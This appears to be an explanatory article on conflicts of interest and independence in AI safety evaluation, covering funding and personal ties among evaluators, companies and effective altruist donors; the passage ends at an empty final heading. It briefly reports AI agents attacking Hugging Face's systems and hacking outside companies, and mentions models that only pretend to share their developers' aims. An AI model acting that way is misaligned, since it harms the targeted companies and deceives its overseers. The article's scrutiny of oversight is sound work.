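# Disclosure norms and independence in AI safety research and commentary

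## What independence and disclosure mean in AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Many people in the field depend on someone who stands to gain or lose from their findings, whether for money, data or a career. Some are paid by frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. Others rely on grants from a few donors who regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Independence means freedom from control or pressure by those who gain or lose from the result, and it comes in degrees. Disclosure means telling readers about a conflict of interest while still doing the work.

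### Who makes claims about AI risk

Most claims about what a new model can do originate with the company that built it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes a routine in which internal teams first test whether the model has dangerous capabilities, then check whether the safeguards against them work. Outsiders can confirm the results or add expertise "where appropriate", which in that account leaves the company to decide when. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, objected in a keynote that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, also count the companies among the key players in designing and marketing AI evaluations generally.

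A third-party evaluation is a test of a company's model, or an examination of its safety practices, by an outside organisation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" for work ranging from audits of one narrow use to certification of a model by an outside body before release. The best-known evaluators of frontier models are small research organisations. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research, and studies whether agents might take actions no human intended and whether anyone would catch them. Transluce and Apollo Research do related work. Commercial firms, such as the contractor Booz Allen, also evaluate AI systems.

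Until recently, a company usually gave the evaluator the finished model shortly before release, the evaluator ran its tests, and a report followed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this testing comes too late and covers too little, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. These concerns have led to the current push for embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems.

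Academics study AI risk from universities, sometimes with company money or data. Governments have their own institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which works on shared testing methods, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute publish analyses and press for laws. Journalists and newsletter writers report on all of this work to the public and judge it. They have begun to cover the evaluators as well as the models. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third parties amid many questions about the field's independence.

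Much of the argument about independence concerns effective altruism, a movement that compares causes by evidence and argument and directs money and careers to those that seem to do the most good. Many of its followers concluded that preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI is among the top priorities, and its donors have paid for much of AI safety research. The field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. "Ties to effective altruism" can therefore mean funding, shared beliefs or friendships, and a researcher can have the funding without the beliefs, or the reverse.

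### The kinds of tie

A conflict of interest is a second interest that could sway a judgement, or could reasonably seem to. Several kinds of ties create such conflicts in AI safety. All the examples here are invented.

- Salary: a company's safety researcher writes the report that clears the company's own model for release.
- Grants: a laboratory that lives on one foundation's money publishes a forecast of the very catastrophe the foundation exists to prevent.
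- Equity: an evaluator tests a model while holding shares in its maker.
- Free access or computing credits: a company lets a nonprofit use its models at no charge, and the nonprofit could not afford to pay.
- Past or hoped-for employment: a tester grades a company's safeguards in March and applies for a job there in April.
- Family: a reporter covers a company where her husband leads a team.
- Shared belief: a campaigner for a halt to AI development referees a paper on whether models deceive their users.
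- Control over publication: a contract gives the company a redaction right, the power to remove material from an evaluator's report before publication.

Control over publication differs from the other items because an evaluator with no shares, grants or friends at the company still lacks independence if the company can remove damaging findings. Shared belief is the most contested item. Everyone who knows enough to judge a question has views on it, so a rule that treated every view as a conflict would leave nobody to judge. Yet definitions in other fields do extend beyond money. *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions*, a study of French decisions on which treatments to reimburse, counts the wish for professional advancement and the wish to favour family and friends as interests, but adds that a person can have several interests without any conflict between them.

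Real ties seldom fit a single item on the list. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 the organisation received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing from the companies themselves. So 38% came from people who work at firms Transluce may evaluate. The companies have no contract to cancel, and the policy rules out any money that would give a funder editorial control, but the donors may well care how a report portrays their employer. METR, another nonprofit in the same line of work, sets different limits. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access that the companies provide.

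### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

Most of the vocabulary comes from medicine and public administration. A US Institute of Medicine report, quoted in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, separates a primary interest, such as the integrity of research, from a secondary one, such as money or a career. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about the primary one, even if no one acts with bias.

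Guidelines for public officials from the OECD (2003), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, distinguish between actual, potential and apparent conflicts of interest. Suppose an evaluator, Dana, tests models for a nonprofit. If she owns shares in the company whose model she is testing, the conflict is actual. If she owns shares in a company that the nonprofit has not yet tested, the conflict is potential, and it becomes actual when she starts work on that company's model. If she sold all her shares long ago but an old web page still lists her as an investor, the conflict is apparent, because readers may reasonably suspect a conflict that does not exist. Later training slides from the OECD (2026) call this a perceived conflict. ISO (2025), the international standards body, applies the same three categories to organisations of every type, including nonprofits.

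A conflict of interest is "actual" when the private interest and the official duty overlap now, whether or not the interest has distorted the official's work. When it has, the preferred term in the OECD guidelines is "misconduct." Under the guidelines, job-hunting also creates a conflict earlier than many people would assume. An official who negotiates future employment before leaving office is commonly considered to have a conflict of interest already, even if no job results.

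A case from 2026 shows why dates matter in judging conflicts of interest. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, for the news site Axios, that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. If so, the board seat created no actual conflict during the investigation, though it would create one if the same investigator assessed OpenAI again. Some readers will still perceive a conflict in the earlier work.

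Perception matters because an evaluation that nobody trusts does little good, even if it is honest. In its policy, METR asks staff to imagine the full details of a conflict of interest in print and then consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

### Four remedies

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. It leaves the tie in place and lets readers decide what to make of it. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a *Fortune* article criticising a White House agreement on AI, appears below a note saying that Desai runs Schellman, which sells the kind of AI assurance the article discusses. A report on how to give outsiders secure access to frontier models, by the British defence think tank RUSI (2026), states that Google supported the project. Neither note shows that the argument is wrong, but a reader who knows of the tie can look harder at the places where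 the argument suits the firm. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* describes the limits of disclosure in the case of charitable foundations, where some conflicts remain irreconcilable even after everyone knows about them and a partial disclosure can mislead.

Recusal keeps the person with the conflict out of the decision or the evaluation. Transluce recuses people from evaluating an AI developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, either directly or through a spouse or dependent. This works as long as somebody else can take over. In a small field the replacement may also have ties, and recusing one employee does not remove a tie that the whole organisation has, such as its main source of income.

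A prohibition forbids the tie itself. METR, for example, bans gifts from frontier company employees, and Transluce bars itself from holding equity in AI developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of evaluators, asks that no frontier company own or govern an embedded evaluator and that no payment depend on the findings. According to the OECD guidelines, however, an overly strict rule can prove unworkable or deter people from serving at all. In AI, a ban on former company staff would exclude many of the people who best know how the models work.

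The strictest remedy is to stop companies from choosing and directly paying their own assessors. At present, a company that wants an outside assessment generally picks the assessor, who then has reason to hope for more work from it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that companies could opt in to a federal clearinghouse, which would collect their fees, accredit auditors and assign one to each job. Auditors would then not lose a client by giving a company bad news. The scheme is still a proposal, and it would leave some ties in place, since an assigned auditor could still have a sister at the company or hope to work there. The government would also oversee the assignment of auditors at a time when, by the memo's own account, federal agencies face growing partisan influence.

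### Why the question is sharper in AI

Outside researchers can buy access to an AI company's released model and test it, but the company holds the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training records and the versions it never released. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that companies hesitate to give access to these, partly because they fear theft. Outsiders therefore often need the company's permission to check its claims, and an evaluator who will need permission again next year has a reason to stay on good terms. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that technology companies control the data that regulators need and have also been a major source of research funding. Their cases come mostly from social media. In one, Meta had to approve every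 experimental design in a joint study with academics, and the project's outside observer called it "independence by permission". The comparison with AI holds closely for access but less so for funding, because philanthropists also fund a good deal of AI safety work. Draft European Union rules could widen access. As the Future of Life Institute (2026) describes them, they would let the European Commission inspect model weights and demand every level of access that a company gives its own employees.

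### Three positions and what divides them

One camp holds that evaluators cannot judge AI companies credibly because they depend too much on them for money, staff and access. A second holds that a small circle of donors, many of them effective altruists, has paid to spread an exaggerated fear of AI. A third holds that published rules, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard from December 2025, can keep such ties within acceptable limits.

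The first two complaints often rest on the same facts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move among all of them. But the complaints imply opposite errors. Evaluators who are too close to the companies should go easy on the models, whereas evaluators who depend on frightened donors for their income should make the models sound worse than they are. Knowing that these ties exist isn't enough to tell which error occurs, or whether either does.

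The dispute is essentially about five questions on which evidence exists. How concentrated are funding and authorship in AI safety? Does funding change what researchers find? Has disclosure worked in medicine and journalism, which have tried it for longer? Can an evaluator be independent of a company that decides what the evaluator may see? How far should a reader discount a claim from someone with an interest in it, given that almost everyone in this field has one?

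## The view that safety evaluators are too close to the AI companies

In its 2026 open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum called on frontier AI companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Joe Bak-Coleman, who had co-written the paper on industry influence over technology research, doubted that the Forum's twelve members would qualify. He argued in a blog post of 28 November that evaluators are too close to the companies they judge.

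### From investors to evaluators

Bak-Coleman traces money from investors in AI companies, through their charities, to the evaluators. An evaluator funded this way may receive no money from Anthropic or OpenAI, but some of its funding comes from people who profit when those companies do well. Its employees may also have former colleagues at those companies or hope to work there. Bak-Coleman doubts that placing a nonprofit between the investor and the evaluator removes the investor's influence.

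His main example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the Forum's members. Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a fellow at a Georgetown University research centre with effective altruist funding, and AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist grantmaker. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Dattani's case is weaker because it connects two evaluators to each other, which affects whether they would criticise each other's work more than whether they would go easy on a company. Bak-Coleman put many such ties on an interactive map with links to sources. He made it with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes.

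He then asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in another industry. In his example, the companies are BP and Shell, the charities have a name like "Carboniferous Giving", and the evaluators call themselves "Cleaner Futures". He asks whether anyone would accept Cleaner Futures as a judge of oil companies, and suggests trying the same test with tobacco, drugs and nuclear technology. Anyone who would reject the arrangement in those industries but accept it in AI needs to explain what is different about AI. Good intentions are not a sufficient explanation, because oil companies could claim them too.

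The last step in Bak-Coleman's argument is that an organisation can't simply declare itself independent. It has to pass the reasonable-outsider test in METR's own conflict of interest policy. Because that test concerns perception, he doesn't need to show that anyone has softened a finding. He expects defenders to reply that a billionaire has moved his shares into a charitable vehicle, or that a former OpenAI employee has sold hers. He thinks these replies miss the point, because his complaint is about the structure and whether the public can trust it.

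The argument is hard to refute because it relies on how evaluators are perceived. This is partly a weakness, because perception depends on what people have been shown. Someone who has seen only a diagram of an evaluator's ties to AI companies will probably trust the evaluator less than someone who has also read its reports.

### The comparison with tobacco

The tobacco version of the argument is several years older. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), presented at a conference in 2021, compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the cigarette industry's. In 1954, as the public was learning about the link between smoking and lung cancer, American cigarette makers ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who safeguard public health. They also set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which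 by 1986 had provided more than $130 million for research that led to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that research was sound, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the people in charge of it, often lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive.

Abdalla and Abdalla draw four aims from this history: to look socially responsible, to influence the universities that take the money, to steer the questions individual scientists ask, and to find receptive academics who may be useful later. They argue that technology companies' funding can serve the same aims. At NeurIPS, the top machine learning conference, all but one of the ethics-related workshops from 2015 to 2019 had at least one organiser with a current or recent tie to a big technology company. (The exception featured four heads of AI from big banks.)

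Abdalla and Abdalla argue that industry money distorts research whatever the giver intends. They do not claim that technology companies mean to corrupt anyone, and they had no evidence comparable to what lawsuits revealed about cigarette makers' motives. They would rather eliminate or sharply reduce relationships with industry than disclose them, a remedy they call "sequestration". They concede that the tobacco analogy is imperfect and that they chose it partly to "leverage the negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. Bak-Coleman's oil company test relies on a similar reaction. The test can expose a double standard but can't show that the two industries work alike.

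The comparison partly fits evaluators. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council supported, as evidence of the industry's social responsibility. An AI company can use an outside assessment in much the same way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the company's work with METR as a form of public accountability. Companies can also influence the questions evaluators ask. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them requested by OpenAI, and excluded OpenAI's planned fixes.

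The tobacco comparison fits the funding less well. Cigarette makers paid for the Council directly, and Bak-Coleman's own tobacco example is a foundation that Philip Morris funded. METR takes no money from AI companies. Its nearest tobacco equivalent would be an anti-smoking laboratory with some donors who owned cigarette shares. That would be odd, but still quite different from a laboratory funded by the manufacturer. Transluce is closer to the tobacco case, because in 2025 it got more than a third of its revenue from people who work at frontier companies.

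The likely direction of bias also differs. Cigarette makers funded efforts to cast doubt on whether their product was dangerous, whereas many of the donors who support AI evaluators fear AI. But evaluators are in a worse position than tobacco scientists were because they need a company's permission to test its models, while tobacco scientists could buy cigarettes in any shop.

### The personal ties

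Marriages, friendships and job moves connect evaluators to AI companies more directly than funding does. The most cited of these ties, reported by Curi, is Paul Christiano's marriage to one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August 2026 and published its findings on 26 August. On 9 September, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported Christiano's appointment. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he sits on the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

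METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended, but that doesn't establish when OpenAI first approached him. By the OECD's reasoning about job negotiations, the date of that approach matters more than the date he took the seat, at least if the investigator knew about the approach.

Christiano's board seat is only the newest of his ties. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. According to *Paul Christiano*, a page on METR's website, METR began as a project of his nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and he was once a METR board member and technical adviser but is no longer affiliated with it. So even without the board seat, an investigator of OpenAI was married to a former OpenAI team leader who had helped to oversee METR.

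None of this shows that Christiano wanted a lenient report. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

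The second case is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the funding of AI safety groups. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder. Karnofsky has publicly disclosed the marriage and the financial interest it gives him in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has also written that he would pause AI development worldwide if the choice were his, and that the policies he supports would mostly lower the value of that equity, if they affected it at all. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, and no mechanism that would prevent such influence.

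Karnofsky's connection to METR is less direct. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR thanked him in some of its early work, and that it received ten million dollars from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

People also move directly from companies to evaluators. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had left for METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of the AEF-1 standard, also cites Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. METR lists him as technical staff. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI credits him as a contributor to its GPT-4o safety document. He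 later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

Funders' staff make similar moves. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety programme in 2024, according to her METR staff page. An older page from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, lists her as a board member while she was leading the same funder's grantmaking on technical AI risk research. Ryan Greenblatt, another of the three investigators, worked at Redwood and is now at METR.

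An evaluator's move to an AI company is more troubling than a move from one. A prospective employer can still decide whether to make an offer and how large it will be, while a former employer has little left to offer an evaluator who has sold any shares. According to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's own disclosures, a member of the team behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

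Gyges thinks friendships should count as well. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and that the same history between managers at the audit firm and its client would also matter. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some company staff. Gyges concludes that METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic under auditors' rules.

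### What METR and the companies reply

METR replies first that it takes no funding from AI companies. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press, Chan and Huamani (2026) likewise describe it as a nonprofit that is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. METR also bans donations from employees of frontier companies, which removes one of the most direct connections on Bak-Coleman's map.

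Gyges objects that METR accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, because they are worth money. METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. It used those credits for the investigation itself, so they were more like access given to an inspector than a fee. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. The objection is stronger there, because METR would otherwise have to buy them.

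The second reply is that the field is small. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI researchers have always been a close-knit group and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include expertise, such as the ability to recognise when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Few people have that expertise, and many of them gained it at a frontier company.

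This is a good reason to let evaluators hire former company staff, but a much weaker reason to assign a particular person to a particular company. A former OpenAI researcher can examine Anthropic, and someone negotiating with Anthropic can work on another project until the talks end. Still, Gyges cites a figure of only about 35 employees for METR and believes that very few of them evaluate models. An organisation of that size may soon run out of people without ties.

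### Does a chain of ties carry pressure?

A donor's shares in an AI company can soften an evaluator's report only if pressure passes through three steps. The donor must want a softer report and the charity must be told or guess this, the charity must care enough to act on it, and the evaluator must notice and give way. If each step had an even chance of happening, a figure used purely for illustration, the pressure would affect the report one time in eight. A spouse or prospective employer can influence the evaluator directly, which takes only one step.

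That arithmetic favours the evaluators only for a single chain. With five independent chains of the same kind, the chance that at least one works rises to about 49%. In practice the chains are not independent, since the same few people and charities appear in many of them, and nobody has measured the strength of any link. Counting connections therefore can't show whether the evaluators are too close to the companies.

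The evaluators' published work is a better test of their independence. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from the company's use of AI in research was low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. SaferAI, which rates companies on safety, has lowered Anthropic's score three times, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, although its main funder led an early investment round in Anthropic and an Anthropic researcher advises it on its ratings. Anthropic still ranks first in those ratings.

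These findings count against the idea that ties reliably lead to approval. They can't rule out that evaluators tone down some of what they write, because readers never see the original wording. The best evidence that this happens is a footnote to METR's Hugging Face report. METR wrote there that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. The pressure it described came directly from its need for good working relations with the companies it studies, rather than through a donor or a marriage.

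The findings an AI company would want are also harder to identify than the tobacco comparison suggests. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A regulator might see that estimate as a warning, but an investor might welcome it.

Some ties would even push an evaluator to be harsher. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still has its stake, a damaging report on OpenAI would help one of Goodfire's shareholders. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google has made this kind of argument itself. It questioned the work of a nonprofit critical of Google because Oracle, which had an interest in harming Google, funded the nonprofit.

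Funders can also shape evaluation without pressuring anyone, by deciding which organisations get started. This may be the strongest part of Bak-Coleman's case, because it doesn't require influence to pass through a long chain of intermediaries. A charity that starts an evaluator can pick founders who already share its views. But a charity set up to prevent an AI catastrophe would tend to pick people who take that danger seriously, and they are unlikely to be too lenient.

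## The view that a few donors promote the fear of AI

Critics of effective altruism object to donors who fund like-minded people. They think a few wealthy donors have made an unlikely AI catastrophe look like a mainstream concern, either because the donors believe in it or because an AI company profits from the resulting regulation.

This charge combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that donors pay people to spread alarm. A critic could support it by finding someone who changed position after receiving the money, or a donor who had a say in the text. The second is that donors choose who gets heard. This could be true even if every funded expert is sincere, if those experts lean one way and officials would otherwise have heard something different. The third is that an AI company gains from rules that burden its rivals. To support this, a critic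 would need to name a rule, estimate what it costs each firm, and show that the company pushed for the rule.

### Fellows in Congress

Much of the case goes back to October 2023, when the American news outlet Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico reported that the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. The three senators who led the work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, wanted the government to license AI companies, and his Horizon fellow had come straight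 from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay people to work in government.

Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, called for disclosure instead, so that everyone would know where the fellows came from.

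Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and does not steer fellows to particular offices. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

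This is fairly good evidence that a donor helped to choose who was heard, but much weaker evidence that the choice changed any law. Several offices said senior staff supervised their fellows, and one said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Politico did not compare the fellows' advice with what the senators would have heard without them. That comparison matters because supporters and critics agreed that Congress had very few technical experts of its own. Without Horizon, some offices might have used a fellow from another programme, such as TechCongress, and others might have relied on company lobbyists.

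### RAND and the executive order

The RAND Corporation is a harder case because its researchers wrote policy as well as advising on it. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. That month, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing AI developers to several members of a network of policy groups and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He noted that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final and said its guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

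The timing looks bad for RAND, but it fits better with Open Philanthropy choosing to fund people who already agreed with it than with paying people to change their views. Politico describes both Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, as well-known effective altruists, and the two had worked together in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy's money could give them more staff and a bigger platform for views they already held.

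Politico's newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (December 2023) reported that RAND staff had shaped parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, and that some of their colleagues worried RAND was being used to promote effective altruist ideas. A later letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, cites Politico's finding that RAND personnel gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. According to the letter, the order also included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

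Matheny and Alstott had recently worked at the White House, so officials there may have already agreed with them. That makes six matches out of six less striking than if the officials had started with no views. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, rejected the idea that donors had directed policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he said that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that President Trump had used the same 1970 law to hire AI experts.

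### Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

The 2024 dispute over Dan Hendrycks was about possible personal profit. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. On 19 July, the online publication Pirate Wires (2024) pointed out that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that had launched publicly three days earlier. Gray Swan's AI safety tools seemed well placed to supply the audit data the bill would require, so Hendrycks might have profited from a bill his own organisation had helped to draft.

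Gray Swan (2024) answered within a week. The company took no position on the bill and said it would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million. California's governor vetoed the bill that September (Fortune, 2024).

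The two sides never settled whether the bill would have brought Gray Swan customers, and so whether the conflict was actual or only apparent. The question became much less important once Hendrycks divested. His divestment is also some evidence about his motive, since someone who backed the bill to enrich Gray Swan would be unlikely to give up his shares while his organisation still supported it. However, he divested only after the press had raised the conflict. A rule requiring advocates to declare such stakes when they sponsor a bill would have revealed the conflict earlier.

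### The regulatory capture charge

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of it. In a post on X, he said the company was responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

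If a safety rule cost every AI developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.1% of it, while a startup with $100 million would lose 10%. If the rule exempted the startup, the startup would have the advantage instead.

In Politico's 2023 article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, which would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones that build less dangerous systems. His reply holds for startups that are happy to stay small, but less well for those that hope to build a frontier model, because they would eventually need a licence too.

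So licensing could protect Anthropic. Yet Clark had publicly opposed it in June 2023, because it "looks like picking winners", while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it. However, Matheny, who recommended licensing to Congress, also became a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic's long-term mission. RAND said it had reviewed that seat for conflicts and that he had no financial interest in the company. On this evidence, the capture charge against Anthropic is economically plausible, but there is little support for the claim that the company acted that way. Sacks gave no estimate of what any state rule cost startups compared with Anthropic.

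The donors' financial stake is easier to establish. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2023 he promised to put any returns into philanthropy, and the Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 he transferred the stake, then worth about $500 million, to his charity. He therefore no longer profits from it personally, but the charity still has more to spend when Anthropic does well.

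### The attacks of September 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked several outside companies, Altman, Amodei and other AI leaders called for slower development. The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations that push for tougher rules. Trump told Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax.

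A memo then circulated inside the White House. Its author was a Trump political adviser who did not work there, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Both deny being effective altruists. Scribner notes, however, that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. The denial and the finding are compatible, since a company can take money and staff from a movement its leaders never joined.

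The memo also brought up abortion, veganism and the moral status of shrimp, without tying any of them directly to Dario Amodei. None of this is relevant to whether donors created the fear of AI, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did.

The donors did not invent the fear of AI, which is much older than their money. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Nolan and Forlini (2026) date effective altruism to 2009 in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. This history does not show how many people would be worried today without the donors.

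Many people who have no grant from these donors share the worry. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also called for a slowdown, and both run businesses that a slowdown would affect. Altman is a weaker example, because Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Donor-funded work, including that of reporters and online creators whom some of the same donors support, may have contributed to that figure, but the hacking incidents may have contributed too.

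A small episode from 2023 suggests how donors can amplify a fear without creating it. After Alstott and others testified to a Senate panel, Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney was already frightened, and Alstott, whose institution had received money from Open Philanthropy, made him more so. Industries and charities of every kind try to do the same when they help experts reach Congress.

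The critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist. A Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' claims about AI safety were "bullshit" had invested in an AI company. Whether or not such interests bear on the truth of a claim, the same standard has to apply to both sides.

### Political money on both sides

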